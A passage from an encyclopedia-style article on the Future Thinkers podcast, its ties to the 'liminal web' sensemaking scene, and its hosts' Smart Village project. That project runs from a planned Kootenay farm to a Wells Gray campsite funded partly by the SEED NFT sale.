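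Ivanova and Gilliland mostly took up the practical side of this. They had described their hopes for a retreat centre in episode 104, so the wish for a physical place didn't come from Rutt. But the announcement of his return invited listeners to contribute to the Smart Village, their own attempt to build something like a ProtoB. Future Thinkers' *FTP136* and the neighbouring listings show that the next three episodes included an interview with Miriam Martineau about running an intentional community and a session with Richard Bartlett on self-organising governance. The hosts had live-streamed the Bartlett session a few days before they released Rutt's episode.

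### The podcast's place in the liminal web

Joe Lightfoot published his article on the liminal web in November 2021 and updated it in April 2023, according to *The Liminal Web* by Second Renaissance, a project from the same scene. He defined the liminal web as a collection of thinkers, writers, theorists, podcasters, video makers and community builders with "a high crossover in their collection of perspectives on the world". The definition also includes their audiences. "Liminal" means on a threshold, and Lightfoot thought everyone involved was helping an old culture to die and a new one to be born.

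In *The Liminal Web*, Lightfoot also suggested, half-seriously, that you have joined the network when at least thirty per cent of the intellectual media you consume comes from it.

Future Thinkers was part of the scene before Lightfoot named it. Second Renaissance's *State of Sensemaking 2020* (2020) profiled it as one of thirteen selected groups, along with Emerge, Rebel Wisdom and Game B. The report found that most groups in the scene preferred collective ways of living to individualism. Yet its glossary included "sovereignty" and linked to the hosts' page on self-sovereignty for the meaning. This is good evidence that Ivanova and Gilliland helped spread the term, though Greenhall had used it on their show first.

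A later writer who signs himself JonahW gave the podcast a larger role. In a forum essay also titled *The Liminal Web*, he wrote that the scene emerged between 2015 and 2020 around a handful of podcasts and YouTube channels, including Future Thinkers, Emerge, The Jim Rutt Show, The Stoa and Rebel Wisdom. Future Thinkers was years older than Rebel Wisdom, which launched in 2018, but its early episodes were mostly about technology, so its age alone isn't evidence that the others learned from it.

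The shows shared guests. In June 2019 Ivanova and Gilliland interviewed John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, because they admired his lectures on what he calls the meaning crisis, a widespread loss of purpose and connection. They discussed its causes and practices that might help. Their next guest was Jamie Wheal, who trains people in peak performance. He talked about how to make sense of a world changing faster than people can follow, and how to build communities that hold together.

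After interviewing Wheal, Future Thinkers (2019) released a roundtable with David Fuller and Alexander Beiner, the hosts of Rebel Wisdom, on 12 July. They discussed the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose group of commentators, including Jordan Peterson, who said that mainstream media avoided difficult subjects. According to the Future Thinkers notes, both shows had already interviewed Schmachtenberger, Greenhall and Wheal. Fuller also appeared on Emerge and on Rutt's podcast, and What is Emerging published his conversation with Gilliland and Thorson.

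*The Sense-Making Web*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, gives a sensible explanation for these guest appearances. Podcasters reach new listeners by appearing on one another's shows, and a guest who did well elsewhere is a safe choice. They also have a reason to be nice, because they want to be invited back. The post's author thought this encouraged deeper conversation. But a listener who hears Schmachtenberger's ideas on four podcasts may feel that four sources agree, when the hosts have only interviewed the same guest and had little incentive to challenge him.

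### Criticism of the scene

A systems-thinking blogger who reposted Lightfoot's article liked its reflections but thought much of his list was facile, performative or shallow, and some of it dangerous. The blogger preferred practitioners who live by what they teach and know the history of their traditions, and distrusted anyone who claimed to have found something new. The blogger gave no examples, called these criticisms half-formed, and wondered whether they came from jealousy of other people's success.

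A commenter on LessWrong made a more specific complaint. The post had praised the sensemaking scene for its strong understanding of local community, which the commenter found odd for people who met mainly on podcasts during a pandemic. The commenter pointed out that Hall's discussions of future governance had not yet drawn on existing local governance. Students already govern some of their own affairs, as do the volunteers at Wikidata, a public database whose rules the commenter had helped to shape. These are unglamorous places to try a new way of making decisions, but mistakes there do little harm.

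A defender replied that many leading figures wanted to move towards local community and that most of their projects had barely started. The defender gave the example of Civium, Hall's plan to combine the advantages of local and global communities. The commenter answered that if this was the scene's best thinking, it proved the criticism right, since nothing in it involved learning from communities that already governed themselves. Someone else mentioned a weekly meeting at The Stoa for people building communities, but the commenter couldn't find it on the website.

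Rutt's admission about his own group supports the commenter. The criticism applies less to Future Thinkers than to most of the scene, because Martineau and Bartlett had the kind of experience that the commenter wanted to hear about. Bartlett co-founded Loomio, a tool for group decisions, and directed Enspiral, a network that its members run together. Future Thinkers (2021) dates Bartlett's session to 4 December 2020. The hosts had already begun raising money for a village when they found these guests, so how to govern one was a practical question for them.

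People in the scene had doubts about naming it at all. In the podcast episode *What Good Is Conversation?*, several of them, including Jonathan Rowson and repeat Future Thinkers guest Bonnitta Roy, discussed whether such labels were worth having.

### What became of it

Lightfoot helped hold a death ritual for the liminal web with Peter Limberg, who founded The Stoa. JonahW explains that they hoped it would live on without becoming something people could be members of. The scene had already gone by several names. Erik Haines, quoted in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Rebel Wisdom*, traces it from the Intellectual Dark Web through the meaning crisis and the sensemaking web to the liminal web.

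Some of its main outlets have closed. Fuller and Beiner shut down Rebel Wisdom, and Fuller argued on Other Life's *How the Intellectual Dark Web Ended with David Fuller* that the appetite for unorthodox opinion had run out. He also discussed audience capture, in which hosts drift towards whatever their most loyal fans reward. Teaching has outlasted some of the talk shows. Second Renaissance's *The Sensemaking Course* runs over two weekends online, and Future Thinkers' *What We're Up To* still describes courses on sovereignty, shadow work and taking apart the ego.

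Thorson released the final episode of his podcast, *Emerge*, on 9 January 2025. He wrote that the time for gathering ideas had passed and that people now needed "deeper intimacy and action". Ivanova and Gilliland had acted on a similar belief in 2020, when they began raising money for the Smart Village.

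## The Smart Village in British Columbia

The Smart Village was Ivanova and Gilliland's attempt to start, on a small scale, the kind of prototype civilisation that Schmachtenberger had described. In episode 104 (2019), they hoped for a retreat centre. By autumn 2020, they were planning a settlement with homes, a farm, a workshop and a school, and asking people to lend them money for the land.

They explained the plan most fully to Jim Rutt in *Currents 018* (2020), an episode of The Jim Rutt Show released on 29 October. They had joined his incubator for ProtoBs, and he hurried the episode out to help them find investors. He had also studied how Israeli kibbutzim, or collective settlements, had fared, and he asked about sewers and loan terms as well as ideals.

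### The plan in October 2020

According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018*, the site was 107 acres in the Kootenays, a mountainous region of south-eastern British Columbia. Ivanova said they chose a remote site because it had fewer regulations, which left them freer to experiment. An organic farm had been on the land since at least the 1990s, and its owners, who also had a timber-framing business, planned to stay on as partners. Gilliland wanted to build sample homes on the unzoned part from shipping containers, clay and straw, or hempcrete, a hemp-based building material.

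Ivanova expected to start with no more than twelve people and stop at fifty adults. Newcomers would have a trial stay of a few months, though Gilliland liked the idea of a full year because people change with the seasons. He imagined clusters of seven to ten homes, some sharing almost everything and others more private. Ivanova didn't think more communal living was always better, and wanted introverts to be able to keep their own kitchens.

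Neither host wanted to write a constitution in advance. Gilliland thought the rules should develop through experiment, with regular meetings where people could air grievances. Ivanova pictured everyone sitting in a circle to work things out, with more formal methods once the group grew. When people asked her how something would work, she told them she didn't know. She said she was deliberately leaving room for something new to emerge. Rutt approved, although his own Game B group had broken up after leaving its governance to emerge. He said the kibbutzim had begun with weekly meetings of all members, but found it ridiculous for a hundred people to discuss sewer repairs, so they gave such jobs to committees, which the general meeting could overrule.

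A corporation would own the land, so whoever controlled the company could overrule the circle, though a circle may well be enough for twelve people who get on. Ivanova said they had registered an ordinary corporation because it was the quickest and cheapest way to meet the deadline for buying the property, and that they intended to replace it with something more cooperative. Gilliland had looked into a community land trust, which would own the land on the residents' behalf, but thought it would take too long to set up. He was most interested in blockchain tokens that would represent shares in the property.

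They were seeking C$2 million, mostly to buy the land, with the rest for new homes. About a third was to come from investors in the company. The rest would be loans, typically of $50,000 to $100,000, at 3% interest a year, with repayments starting after five years. On those figures, the village would owe about C$40,000 a year in interest. Ivanova thought the village would repay the loans in about ten years, but the contract set no final date, and Rutt warned that investors wouldn't find this attractive.

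Gilliland said that everyone who had pledged money also wanted to live there. This gave lenders a reason to be patient, but it would make the trial period awkward, because the group might hesitate to turn away someone it owed $100,000. C$2 million also would not pay for much of the village. Rutt estimated that the buildings would cost at least $100,000 per adult, or $5 million for fifty people, and Gilliland said this was close to what the group had predicted.

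At first, residents would mostly support themselves by working online. Gilliland had concluded from their years as nomads that a group gets along well when its members' incomes are separate. The village itself would earn money from short-term rentals, workshops and conferences. Rutt objected that few people outside a fairly elite group can live as digital nomads. Gilliland thought many more could do it than most people expect, and Ivanova suggested that short-term volunteers could work in exchange for room and board.

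Rutt's objection also affects what the village could test. If residents live on income from outside, they can find out how to share land and settle disputes, but they won't learn whether a different economy could support them, which Schmachtenberger's prototype would also have had to test.

Ivanova took the lead on food and schooling. She wanted a farm that imitated an ecosystem, with many species and improving soil, but admitted they were new to farming as a business. The owners had advised her to start with several small experiments, after making the mistake of starting with 200 deer in their own first year of raising them. She had little faith in state schools and hoped to start a cooperative school with other local families, many of whom already taught their children at home.

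She was also less excited than Gilliland about technology. He hoped that self-driving cars would soon let residents work during the ninety-minute trip to Nelson, the nearest city. She replied that low-tech solutions are sometimes more resilient, and wanted a plan that would still work if people had to drive themselves.

The hosts answered further questions on The Stoa while they still planned to use the Kootenay site. Future Thinkers lists management, rules and conflict resolution among the topics of that session.

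### From the Kootenays to Wells Gray

They never purchased the farm in Meadow Creek. According to Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Update* (2021), they had secured enough money, but withdrew to protect their investors after an appraisal valued the property well below the asking price. This was prudent, because lenders may have to sell the land to recover their money.

The hosts asked their audience to look for other properties, including ones not publicly for sale. They had read in Mark Frazier's book *Founding Startup Societies* that landowners and local governments sometimes donate land to such projects. After several months, they widened the search beyond the Kootenays because they had struggled to find affordable land with the right zoning, according to Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Updates*.

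On 28 April 2021, Future Thinkers (2021) announced a 400-acre property with an RV campsite, a private lake, forest and a golf course. It is beside Wells Gray Provincial Park, about half an hour from Clearwater, a town in the interior of the province. This is a different property from the one in the Kootenays, which the hosts did not buy. They completed the Wells Gray purchase in June 2021, according to Future Thinkers' *Our Story*. The Future Thinkers "about" page dates it to 2020, probably because they began raising money that year.

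In the Kootenays, the hosts would have started with fertile soil and experienced farmers. At the new site, Wells Gray, they took over a holiday business, which could bring in money from the first summer but also needed staff, repairs and customers. They would have to build up the farm themselves, in a place where it can freeze at night in May and October.

### Blockchain before the village

The hosts decided to raise some of the money by selling digital tokens, which suited their long-standing interest in blockchains. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single bank, company or government controls it. Buterin had been an early guest on the show, and the hosts later made videos on the subject. Those listed in Future Thinkers' *Videos* include "7 Ways The Blockchain Can Save The Environment and Stop Climate Change" and "Blockchain: The Collective Planetary Brain".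 Aeternity, a blockchain project, sponsored the second video, so it is better evidence of the hosts' enthusiasm than of what the technology can do.

The hosts spoke publicly about the smart village in 2018. According to Future Thinkers, Ivanova was a panellist at the Blockchain Economic Forum in Singapore in February, and both hosts were panellists at the Voice of Blockchain conference in Chicago in August. Between those events, they joined a panel at the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference.

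Two interviews connected the technology to government. In *Podcasts and videos about the blockchain*, Gilliland and Ivanova describe episode 70 as a discussion with Pia Mancini about upgrading democracy for the internet age. Mancini, a political scientist and activist, co-founded Democracy Earth, which developed blockchain voting, and Open Collective, which lets groups raise and spend money in public view. In episode 86, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which runs the Oslo forum, discussed technologies that could help people resist authoritarian governments.

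Gladstein's concern explains much of blockchain's appeal. People who can't trust their government or bank may still want to agree on who owns what. A dozen neighbours need blockchain less, since they can keep a shared account book and question whoever fills it in. The technology is more clearly useful for collecting money from supporters around the world, which is what the hosts did first.

### The SEED token

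They announced that the NFT sale would take place on 1 June 2021. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a blockchain entry that is unique or one of a limited number. Unlike dollars, which are interchangeable, each NFT can stand for a particular picture, ticket or membership. Owning one proves only that you hold the token, and any further benefit depends on the seller providing what they promised.

The village's NFT was called the SEED. According to Future Thinkers, a buyer got a piece of digital art, membership of a private group that would collaborate on experiments at the village, possible access to later tokens, and a tree planted in their name. The art was partly a game in which buyers could "plant" their SEED, which would then turn into a random plant from the village's design and change over time. For instance, a digital hemp plant might become a brick in a hempcrete building.

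The SEED was similar to a membership in a village that hadn't been built yet. It didn't make the buyer a part-owner of the land, although Gilliland had been interested in tokens that would.

Future Thinkers offered four kinds of token and promised a real tree or plant for every SEED sold. The table shows how many plants this would require if the hosts sold every token.

| Token | Number available | SEEDs per token | Plants promised |
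|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 |
| Silver | 100 | 120 | 12,000 |
| Gold | 10 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Diamond | 1 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Total | 1,111 | | 39,500 |

That would be about a hundred plants per acre on the 400 acres, which is feasible, as foresters often plant trees more densely. The value of the promise depends on what the hosts planted. In the press release *First Ever NFT Launches to Fund Smart Village and Regenerative ‘Living Lab’*, Future Thinkers described planting trees to restore previously logged forest, but its earlier announcement allowed a single hemp plant instead. Hemp is useful for building but lives for only one season, so it can't replace a tree in a forest. It is unclear how many trees the hosts have planted.

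The sale was also meant to help complete the land purchase, due on 18 June. In later sales the hosts hoped to use NFTs as tickets, as advance bookings for accommodation and as a way to pay for particular buildings. Ivanova said in the press release that they would share what they learned with other communities for free.

The campaign reached its $2 million goal. Future Thinkers lists $830,000 as "raised" and $1,170,000 as "financed", which presumably means borrowed. It doesn't say how much came from NFTs. The hosts thanked SEED buyers afterwards and said they couldn't have done it without them. Yet *Our Story* credits family, friends and listeners with supplying just enough money, and the hosts had been collecting loans and investments for months before the first token went on sale.

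About a year after the purchase, they announced PortalDAO, a successor to the SEED. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members usually make decisions by voting with blockchain tokens. PortalDAO would run the experimental side of the village and connect it with similar projects elsewhere. People would join by buying an NFT from the Archetypes collection, and SEED holders would get a new token for free.

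This would have put some of the governance into practice, but a token holder abroad could vote for an experiment and leave residents to deal with the results, whereas people in Ivanova's circle would have to live with their own decisions. The timing was also poor, because the market for NFTs collapsed in 2022. It is unclear whether the DAO ever made a decision about the village.

### A campsite with a golf course

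In August 2021, Future Thinkers (2021) declared the village "officially started" and directed visitors to the website of the Wells Gray resort. More than 3,000 people came in the first two months. The hosts took this as a sign of far more interest in the land and the project than they had expected. But these were summer visitors to an established campsite beside a popular park, and many may never have heard of the village. Hipcamp's *Wells Gray Golf & RV Resort* advertises the resort for family getaways, with cabins and corrals for guests' horses.

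In their first year there, the hosts repaired sewers and water lines, learned to drive and fix heavy machinery, installed satellite internet and planned gardens. They also made a video called "Hard Lessons From The First Year at The Village". Gilliland appeared without Ivanova on Earth Regenerators' *Episode 15*, where he discussed the early difficulties and advised people starting similar projects.

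For the summer of 2023 they invited volunteers to help with jobs such as installing a bathroom, renovating tiny cabins and putting up domes for campers. Future Thinkers' *Village Work-Stay Exchanges* describes the village as "still in its infancy", with an RV park, a campsite and a golf course. Volunteers could camp and play golf in return for their work but had to bring their own food, although in 2020 Ivanova had expected to provide both room and board.

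Future Thinkers' *Smart Village* describes much larger plans, including a permaculture farm, a workshop, a recording studio, a gym and isolation tanks, and says the whole project will take more than ten years. Having only a campsite after two summers was not a failure by that schedule, but it meant that the ideas the hosts set out to test, such as circle meetings, trial periods and a cooperative school, had not yet produced results that other communities could copy. It is unclear whether the village has since gained permanent residents or a cooperative owner.

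Building the village seems to have replaced making the podcast. The last guests included Daniel Christian Wahl, who writes about regenerative cultures, and Michael Meade, a storyteller who took questions about rites of passage. Gilliland and Ivanova then released two episodes about the village. The second, on using NFTs to plant trees, came out on 27 May 2021 and is the newest in their Apple feed. They took over the resort a few weeks later.
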